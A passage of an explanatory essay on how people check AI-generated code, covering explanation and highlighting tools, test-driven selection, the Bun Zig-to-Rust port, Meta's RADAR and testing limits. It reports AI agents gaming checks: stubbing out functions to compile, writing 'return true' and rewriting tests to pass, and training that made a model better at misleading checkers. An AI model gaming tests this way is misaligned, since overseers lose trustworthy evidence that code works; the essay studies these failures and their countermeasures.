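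A reader who misunderstands an idiom may not think to ask for a plainer version, which is a reason to show one automatically. Zhang examined 154 Stack Overflow questions about the nine idioms, and in 57 of them the person asking had misunderstood what the idiom did or wrongly blamed it for a problem.

Zhang checked DeIdiom by running projects' own tests before and after it rewrote 6,672 pieces of code. It rewrote 99.5% of them correctly, and a manual review of 900 rewritings found no mistakes. In one failure, the original line, `(f_annotation, f_value) = f_def`, stops the program with an error if `f_def` contains three items instead of two. DeIdiom's plainer version took the first two items and continued, which hid the problem.

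Twenty students then answered 27 multiple-choice questions about idioms from real projects. Half of the students saw only the idiom, and the other half also saw DeIdiom's version beside it. They could search the web but not run the code. These are some of the results:

| Idiom | Correct with idiom only | Correct with both versions | Difference in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 58% | 94% | 23% faster |
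| Chained comparison | 40% | 90% | 37% faster |
| `else` after a loop | 40% | 97% | 35% faster |
| List comprehension | 80% | 100% | 19% faster |
| Several variables in a `for` line | 60% | 87% | 6% faster |
| Several assignments in one line | 47% | 97% | 6% slower |

The gains are large, but the plain version sometimes showed the answer. For one question, students had to say how many inputs the code `VideoWriter_fourcc(*'mp4v')` passed to a function, and the plain version listed all four (`'m', 'p', '4', 'v'`). The students also had to work out what the code did, not whether it did what somebody wanted.

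Replacing idioms with longer code can also make a program harder to read. DeIdiom turned `for (i, j), t_ij in single_amplitudes` into a loop with three extra lines that picked out values by position, such as `j = tar[0][1]`, and students sometimes misread those lines. It turns the condition `if fuzzy:`, which checks whether a value counts as true, into a call to a new function that compares the value with 14 things Python treats as false, and it adds two lines to import libraries. Someone who knows the idiom would find this version much worse. Keeping the idiom in the program and showing the plain version beside it, as in the experiment, avoids most of these problems.

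DeIdiom would give limited help with the faulty `reverseWords` function. It would turn each list comprehension into a loop, but leave `[::-1]` inside the loop because slices are not among the nine idioms it converts. The student who had never seen two colons used like that would still be stuck. The tool doesn't explain library functions either, so the line with `merge` would stay unchanged.

### Explanations beside the code

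*Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) added short explanations next to the code to help with unfamiliar library functions. When Copilot suggested a line, a label appeared under each important part of it. For longer suggestions, labels in the margin described whole blocks. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote the labels, with instructions to use fewer than 15 words for each part of a line.

Thirty-two programmers, mostly master's and doctoral students, edited images with OpenCV, a library that few of them knew well. Each did one task with Ivie and another with a chatbot built into the editor. After each task, they answered 20 timed yes-or-no questions about the function Copilot had suggested and its settings. They got 90.2% right after using Ivie and 65.0% after using the chatbot. Guessing would get about half right, so the chatbot users had learned fairly little.

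The quiz may have suited Ivie, because its answers were short descriptions much like the labels. Yan and colleagues checked some of the sessions and found that the chatbot had given matching descriptions about as often, but in the middle of much longer text. That supports their view that the explanation's length and position made the difference. But 22 of the 32 people said it was useful to ask the chatbot follow-up questions, which Ivie didn't allow.

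Participants did not have to find errors in the code or in Ivie's explanations. The researchers judged 97 of 100 sampled explanations correct, so participants seldom saw a wrong one. They felt they understood the code better with Ivie, and they did, but a clear, well-placed explanation could give them the same feeling when it was wrong.

Ivie's labels are also attached to text that is already in the code. In `patients.merge(visits, on="id")`, no text deals with unmatched patients, so the short label for `merge` would have to mention them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Ivie can't attach an explanation to a setting that the model left out.

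### Highlighting doubtful code

If one character in a long program is wrong, explaining every line may not help much. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied whether highlighting could direct people to likely errors, and compared two ways of choosing what to highlight.

One way is to highlight the tokens to which the model gave a low probability, below about 69% in one experiment. But a low probability may only mean that several tokens would have been good choices, as with the name of a new variable.

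The other way is to highlight the code that programmers are likely to change. The researchers had six programmers correct each piece of code, then highlighted the tokens that at least four had changed.

In one task, OpenAI's Codex wrote a function to convert numbers to base 7, but it added an extra 0 to every answer. The highlighting based on edits marked only that 0, while the highlighting based on probability marked correct words such as `if`, `else` and `return`.

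Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three programs, with at most ten minutes per program. Two of the programs had highlighting, a different kind for each, and the third had none.

| Highlighting | Average time in minutes | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 38% |
| Low probability | 9.6 | 30% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 | 50% |

People were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones. They were also faster than people with no highlights, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no reason to highlight low-probability tokens, and only weak evidence that edit-based highlights help people correct more errors.

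The edit-based highlights were also unrealistically good, because six people had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code from records of earlier edits, and would presumably make more mistakes. Even with these highlights, some participants complained that they didn't know whether to delete the marked text, replace it or add something.

Highlighting some of the code could also make readers think the rest is correct. Deleting the extra 0 from the base-7 function let it pass every test the participants had, but it still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted it in that state, compared with two of the 11 who had no highlights. Those three finished sooner on average, after 6.8 minutes instead of 7.5. The sample is too small to show that highlights make readers careless, but the possibility is worth testing.

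### Showing what the code does

A reader who doesn't know a function can still see what it did to some data. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes LEAP, an editor that keeps running the code and shows the values of its variables beside each line.

One of their tasks was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the pair that came first in the alphabet if there was a tie. In "catcat", "ca" and "at" both occur twice, so the answer is "at". A program that ignores the tie rule might return "ca", which looks reasonable. With live values, the reader would also see the tally `{"ca": 2, "at": 2, "tc": 1}` and could notice the tie.

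Seventeen people, most of them students, chose among five AI suggestions for this task, none of them fully correct. They did the same for a task with a pandas table, where two of the five were correct. Eight of the people could see live values, while the other nine had to run the code themselves and print any values they wanted to see.

Everyone with live values judged the suggestions accurately. In the group without them, three people accepted a program that ignored the rule about ties, and three ran out of time before they finished checking the pandas suggestions. This is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.206 for each task). The group without live values was, if anything, slightly more confident in its answers to the letter-pair task.

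One of the people who missed the tie had relied on a comment about resolving ties alphabetically. The code below the comment did not do this, just as the psychology student's program never merged any bursts.

Live values seem especially useful for unfamiliar libraries. On the pandas task, people who had them typically spent 14% of their time looking at the list of suggestions, compared with 30% for people without them. One participant said "jargony" code was clearer when they could see its results. However, the display covers only the input the reader has supplied. With "papa" as the text, "pa" occurs twice and "ap" once, so there is no tie and every displayed value would be correct.

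*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for revealing inputs on the user's behalf. A model writes several versions of a program and several tests. The tool runs every test on every version, then shows the user a test that some versions pass and others fail. The user decides whether the test is right, and the tool discards the versions that conflict with that answer.

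For the teacher who wanted the three best scores, the test might be:

`top3([90, 90, 80, 70]) == [90, 90, 80]`

A teacher who wanted three different scores would reject this test. The tool would then discard `sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:3]`, and the teacher wouldn't need to know what a slice is. The teacher would also learn from the test that the original request was ambiguous, which they might not have noticed by reading the code.

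To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many versions pass it and how many fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. If two versions pass and three fail, the test scores 2/3. If all five pass, it scores 0, because the user's answer could not separate them. A test that scores close to 1 will remove about half of the versions whichever answer the user gives.

Fifteen programmers, most with over five years of Python experience, tried to pick the correct program from several suggestions. Each task began with four wrong programs written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one from a published collection of programming problems. The programmers did one task without tests, one in which they accepted or rejected two tests, and one in which they saw only the tests' inputs and had to supply the outputs.

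| What people did first | Average correctness (0 to 1) | Average confidence (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 13.5 |
| Accepted or rejected two tests | 0.84 | 15.9 |
| Supplied the outputs of two tests | 0.64 | 15.9 |

Only the improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant. Confidence didn't change significantly. Of all these tools, TiCoder has the best evidence that it helps people tell right code from wrong. But some of the improvement came from the tool usually removing one or two wrong suggestions before people started reading, which made even a guess more likely to be right.

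However, a user's mistake can make the tool discard correct programs. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer put 3. For them, the tool then discarded every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it, and they recommend letting users skip a test when they aren't sure.

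### Splitting an analysis into steps

People can confirm a test only if they know the right answer. In a data analysis they often don't, but they may still know what assumptions the analysis should make. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Of the 301 messages the participants sent, 36 corrected an assumption ChatGPT had made.

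The researchers therefore built two tools that list the model's assumptions in English and let the user edit them. One goes through the analysis step by step, showing the assumptions for each step with the code that follows from them. The other shows all the assumptions first, then a plan, then the code. In the clinic example, one assumption might be "Include only patients with at least one visit," which a doctor could reject without knowing pandas.

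Eighteen people tried the two new tools and an ordinary chat assistant. They felt more in control with the new tools and found it easier to check and correct the analysis, but they were no faster or more successful at the tasks. A small improvement could have gone unnoticed with 18 people, but the result is a good reason not to judge such tools by how users feel about them.

A correct list of assumptions doesn't guarantee correct code either. The model could write "Include all patients" and then use a `merge` that drops some of them. The doctor would approve the assumption but would still need to count the patients in the result.

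### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers could also train a model to produce answers that are easier to check. But training can have the opposite effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing simple tests, its wrong programs became harder for students to catch.

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a method called a prover-verifier game. One model, the prover, writes solutions to problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to judge whether they are correct. In some rounds the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in others for wrong solutions that it accepts. The verifier gradually gets better at rejecting wrong solutions, while the prover, when rewarded for correct solutions, learns to write ones that a weaker model can check.

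As training went on, people working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones, so the same game produced a model better at misleading them. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check.

The problems were primary-school maths, where every step of the reasoning is written out. In code, library functions hide some of the steps. The method might still help with unstated defaults, because a verifier that can't determine whether `merge` keeps unmatched patients would be more likely to accept code that specifies this.

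## Whether every line still needs a human reader

Even code that is easy to check takes time to read, and agents can now write it much faster than anyone can read it. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the job took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at peak.

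### The arithmetic of volume

A commonly advised upper limit for code review is 400 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need about 2,520 hours to read the 1,009,272 lines added by the finished Bun port. Someone comparing the new code with the old would also have to read the 535,496 original lines, which would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks of 40 hours. The total is nearly 3,900 hours.

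In a ten-month study of code review at Cisco that ended in 2006, 50 developers used a tool from Smart Bear Software to review every change to a conferencing program. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a summary from Smart Bear's side, advises reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Conley reports in a blog post on the study that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, they found fewer than average in 87% of cases.

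This is only a rule of thumb, and it comes from a company that sells a review tool. The study counted the defects reviewers found per thousand lines, but nobody knew how many the code contained. Reviewers may also read faster when the code is simple and has few defects. The study defined a defect as any change that wouldn't have happened without the review, so a better variable name could count as one.

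Other guidelines recommend 200 lines an hour or fewer, which would double the time. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, Bun's new code would take about 1,000 hours to read, and the Cisco study suggests that anyone going faster than that isn't really looking at the code.

### How Sumner checked the port

Sumner read a lot of the Rust alongside the original Zig, but nowhere near all of it. He relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which were written in a third language, TypeScript, and so could check either version of the program. On one Linux system, Bun ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner did not delete or skip any of them, and he confirmed that they were running.

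Two more copies of Claude reviewed every change before it was merged. They saw the change but none of the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to another library and then freed that memory while the library was still using it. The code compiled without errors and looked plausible, but one of the reviewing copies caught the mistake.

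When the same kind of problem kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point Claude was replacing difficult functions with empty ones to get files to compile, and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer did. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, so they closely resemble the false carryover that misleads people who switch languages. Here is a simplified version of one:

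```
assert(add_file(path) == expected);          // Zig
debug_assert!(add_file(path) == expected);   // Rust
```

Each line adds a file to a list and checks the result. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always adds the file. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside its brackets from the version users receive, so that version never added the file. The version developers use to find bugs worked normally.

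Sumner writes that anyone who understands the original Zig will understand the translated Rust. That is probably true of most lines, but someone who relies on their knowledge of Zig to read Rust would approve this one.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Sumner has an interest in the result, since he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Bun was also unusually suitable for this approach. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the team already had a huge set of tests, whereas a scientist who asks for a new analysis usually has neither.

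### What developers say they still read

Few teams have to deal with a million new lines in 11 days, but many have a smaller version of the same problem. LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs events for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, gives these results, among others:

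| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it | 82% |
| They understand the intent of the code but not every detail | 58% |
| Their organisation relies on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| They are very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |

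The first two rows suggest that people often review code without understanding every line. The 47% presumably includes some organisations that also have people review the code.

The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if people think human reviewers can't cope. Only 325 of the 377 respondents finished the questions. "Very confident" is also a demanding standard, and somebody who only skims their colleagues' code could meet it by skimming the AI's code too. The 82% isn't directly comparable with Sonar's earlier finding that 48% of developers always check AI-generated code before committing it, because one survey asked about "most or all" code and the other about "always".

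Some teams may have stopped reading without deciding to. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, another company that sells to this market. As teams went from using little AI to using a lot, the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. The article doesn't give the starting level, so the absolute increase could be small. Osmani thinks reviewers couldn't keep up, and that merging unread code then became normal.

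### Reading everything you submit

Some large open-source projects still require a human reader. LLVM, which makes compiler components, lets contributors use any tool they like. But they must read and review all generated code before asking anyone else to look at it, and they should be able to answer questions about it. The project advises newcomers to start with changes small enough to understand fully.

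The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has much the same rule. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tell people not to submit anything they can't understand and defend, and to expect more scrutiny as the share of tool-generated code rises. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. It also forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to contribute the code.

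LLVM's argument is mostly about fairness to its maintainers. Reviewing a change takes their time, so the change should be useful enough to justify it. A contributor who submits unread AI output leaves all the checking to the maintainers. This would be a good reason for the rule even if reading caught few errors.

The rule also partly restores the obstacle that Spinellis thinks generated code removes. A contributor who can't answer a question about their own change shows that they don't understand it. However, they could paste the question into a chatbot and send back its answer. LLVM's policy discourages this, but a maintainer may not be able to tell when it happens.

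In practice, the rule limits a change to what one person can read. A contributor who wanted to submit something the size of the Bun port would have to spend more than a year reading it. But both projects accept that some changes don't need the usual human reading, if they trust the process that produced them. The kernel guidelines don't cover purely mechanical changes, such as renaming a variable, and LLVM exempts a bot that helps to maintain its build files.

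### Reading according to risk

Osmani argues that how carefully to review a change depends on what happens if it breaks, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. A prototype with no users needs much less reading than a ten-year-old program that handles people's money. In *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), he adds that he still reads code but deliberately chooses where tests and other automatic limits are enough.

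Anthropic's Claude Code team takes a similar view. Willison (2026) quotes Osmani and two co-authors, who call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

At Meta, the amount of code in each merged change roughly doubled in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, those figures imply about three times as much code per developer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta has tried on a very large scale to decide which changes can be merged without the usual review.

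For most AI-generated changes, RADAR works in three stages:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain kinds of code, including code that falls under SOX, a US law on companies' financial reporting.
2. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident, such as a service failing. Only changes below a certain score continue. By default this is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for types of change with a good record.
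3. A language model reads the change. It can approve only changes that it classes as safe, such as removing unused code, and only if it rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

Changes by people have to pass a similar set of checks, and by default only the safest 5% qualify.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Compared with other changes, the ones RADAR reviewed caused incidents a fiftieth as often, and developers undid them a third as often. But RADAR chose these changes because they looked safe, so they should have caused fewer problems whoever reviewed them.

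Selection alone could produce a large difference. In an example from the paper, the model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes are then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal, but they add that experts examined each incident and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, reading these changes would have taken a lot of time and prevented few incidents.

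Reading code according to risk is difficult because somebody has to judge the risk before anyone reads the code properly. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention. Unfamiliar defaults make the risk harder to judge. Suppose an agent tidies up the clinic's program and replaces the pandas function `join` with `merge`. The two functions have different defaults, so the program now drops the patients with no visits, but the change looks like one of style and a system could easily class it as safe.

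### Replacing reading with other evidence

StrongDM, a security software company, goes much further. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) writes that the company's AI team forbids people from writing or reviewing code. The team describes what the software should do, and agents write and revise code until it passes the team's checks.

Ordinary tests weren't enough for this. Agents sometimes wrote `return true`, which does none of the work but passes a test that only checks for the answer "true". They could also rewrite the tests to match their code. The team therefore wrote scenarios describing what a user would do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the files the agents could edit. A language model estimated how often the results would satisfy the user. The team also built copies of services such as Slack and Google Sheets, so it could run thousands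 of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

McCarthy gives no figures for how many errors reach customers, so it is hard to say how well this works. The copies could also contain mistakes. If an agent builds a copy of Google Sheets that handles empty cells incorrectly, code with the same mistake will pass tests run against it.

choutos (2026), in *Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It*, makes a more general case. On this view, reading is just one way to get evidence that code is correct, and it can't be the main way when there is a lot of code. That seems right as far as it goes. Whether people can stop reading then depends on how good the other evidence is.

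### How far tests can go

Tests cover only the cases that somebody chose. If a model writes code on the mistaken assumption that `merge` keeps every patient, it will probably not test a patient with no visits, and its tests will pass. If the mistaken assumption is that the study should leave those patients out, the model may even write a test that requires the result to exclude them, and that test will pass because it contains the same mistake as the code.

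Property-based testing, one of the methods choutos recommends, reduces the first problem. The programmer still has to think of and write a rule that should always hold, such as "every patient in the first table also appears in the result". A tool then tries hundreds of inputs, including unusual ones, and would probably soon generate a patient who has no visits.

Random testing also finds common errors much more reliably than rare ones. If code fails on 1% of inputs, the chance that 300 random inputs all pass is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it fails on one input in 10,000, the chance is about 97%. Testing tools improve these odds by favouring values that often cause trouble, such as zero and empty lists, but they can still miss an error that depends on an unusual combination of values.

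Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small changes to the code and runs the tests again to see whether they notice. Suppose the only test for the teacher's function is:

`top3([50, 90, 70]) == [90, 70, 50]`

If the tool changes `[:3]` to `[:4]`, the test still passes, because there are only three scores to return. The programmer learns that the test needs a longer list. But the tool only changes what is already in the code, so it won't reveal that the teacher wanted three different scores if neither the code nor the tests deal with ties. So choutos goes too far in suggesting that if a set of tests catches every such change, any code that passes the tests must do exactly what they describe.

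When new code replaces old code, a program can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. choutos calls the new code "almost certainly correct" wherever the results match, but they also match wherever the new code repeats an old mistake. Claude copied one such mistake from Bun's old code into the Rust version, which made the program try to use a position just past the end of a list. A different porting mistake then made the copied one much easier for real projects to trigger.

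Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. It may duplicate something the project already has, or be so convoluted that nobody wants to maintain it. Developers in Becker and colleagues' study rejected more than half of the AI suggestions they got in early 2025. Current models do much better, but tests still don't measure most of these qualities.

### Whether AI reviewers see what the author missed

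AI reviewers now find many bugs that people miss, as the test on bugs from real pull requests showed. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced its AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. Anthropic sells the reviewer, and the figures count comments instead of errors, but they suggest that people had been approving many changes with little comment.

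A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that 20% of the errors depend on something that neither model knows, and that each reviewer catches 87.5% of the others. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they miss about 21%, and adding a third similar reviewer would hardly help. (These numbers are illustrative.)

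Two reviewers checked every change in the Bun port. They weren't shown the author's reasoning, which probably made them less likely to repeat it. But they were copies of the same model, with the same knowledge of Zig and Rust. That may be why both missed the `debug_assert!` line, although they could also have missed it by chance.

Different tools may have less in common. Understanding Data's *AI Code Review* describes Osmani's comparison of four AI reviewers, which together flagged 617 places in some code. Of these, 93.4% were flagged by only one reviewer, and none were flagged by all four. The article treats this as proof that each extra reviewer adds coverage, but reviewers that raised many false alarms would also rarely agree. We would need to know how many of the 617 were real errors to tell which explanation is right.

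In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This is a good way to filter out false alarms, but people who check only the flagged code will miss any problems the tool missed.

### What a proof leaves to read

A formal proof shows that code meets its specification for every input the specification covers. A computer can check the proof, so nobody has to read the proof or, in principle, the code.

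LLVM's policy describes a proof from a tool called Alive2 as a strong sign that a contribution is correct. Alive2 tries to prove that a compiler can replace one piece of code with a faster one without changing what a program does. For example, a compiler might replace a multiplication by 2 with a shift, which moves the binary digits one place to the left:

```
mul i8 %x, 2        ; the original
shl i8 %x, 1        ; a correct replacement
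shl nsw i8 %x, 1    ; a wrong replacement
```

The only difference between the last two lines is `nsw`, which lets the compiler assume that the result stays within range. The largest value of these 8-bit numbers is 127, so that assumption is false when `%x` is 64. A reader who had never seen `nsw` could easily skip over it, but Alive2 would reject the replacement and give a value of `%x` for which it fails.

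This works well partly because the old code serves as the specification. For new software, somebody has to write one, and it can be as hard to read as code. Here is a statement about a payment function in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check:

`pay balance amount = balance - amount`

If `balance` and `amount` are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction in Lean never goes below 0, so `3 - 5` is 0. The specification seems to require that a payment reduce the balance by the right amount, but a program that lets a customer with £3 pay £5 and then shows a balance of £0 satisfies it, and the proof will be valid. The specification should have required the payment to fail when the customer doesn't have enough money.

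The mistake is another false carryover, because the minus sign looks like ordinary subtraction. A short specification still takes much less time to read than a long program, so a proof can save a lot of reading. But someone who knows the notation and the problem still has to read those few lines. A proof also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as whether the bank's computer responds as expected.

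### A throwaway script, an analysis and a payment system

Take a 30-line script that somebody will use once to rename holiday photos by date. It contains this line:

`os.rename(photo, date + ".jpg")`

On Linux and macOS, `os.rename` silently replaces any file that already has the new name, so a script that names photos by date would leave only one of ten photos taken on the same day. Reading the script takes about five minutes, but someone who doesn't know how `os.rename` behaves won't spot the problem. Running the script on a copy of the folder and counting the photos is a better check. If the count is unchanged and the names look right, there is little reason to read the code.

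This depends on what the script can access, though. *Code Review That Scales* (2025) points out that a small internal tool may hold a credential that lets it change a company's live data. A mistake in such a script could do a lot of harm, even if the code is short and only used briefly.

A scientific analysis might have 250 lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading them would take less than 40 minutes, so the argument that there is too much code to read hardly applies. Someone new to pandas would need longer, but they may have spent months collecting the data. They also have to describe their method in a paper, and they can't do that accurately if they don't know which patients the program left out.

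The scientist doesn't have to give every line the same attention. They can check the plotting code mostly by looking at the plots. The lines that combine tables, exclude people or fill in missing values deserve much closer reading, with the documentation open, because they determine what the study measures. Counting the patients before and after each of these steps would expose the problem with `merge`, and running the whole analysis on invented data with a known answer would test parts that the scientist can't follow.

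A payment system needs more than either of these. If it handles a million payments a day, an error in one payment out of 10,000 will affect about 100 customers a day, and as shown above, 300 random tests would probably miss it. Some errors also depend on timing. Suppose the bank takes the customer's money but its reply gets lost. The program treats the payment as failed and tries again, so the customer pays twice. Tests in which the simulated bank always replies will never reveal this error. A developer who has worked on payments would know to look for an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request.

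Even people who are willing to skip most code reading tend to want a human to read financial code. Meta excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) from RADAR. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review, but changes to payment logic should go to an engineer who owns that part of the program.

Someone also has to answer for the system when it goes wrong. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, which discusses StrongDM, notes that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work. LeadDev asked respondents who is accountable for how a change behaves when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it, and 48% chose the person who requested the change. That person may never have seen the code. Reviewing also spreads knowledge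 of a program through a team, as Greiler's *From Peer Review to Self-Review* points out, and tests don't do that. This knowledge helps when something urgent breaks, such as payments.

That doesn't mean a person has to read everything the payment company's agents write. A new paragraph on the help page can probably go out unread, but a one-line change to how refunds are rounded should wait until someone who understands both the rounding function and the refund rules has read it.
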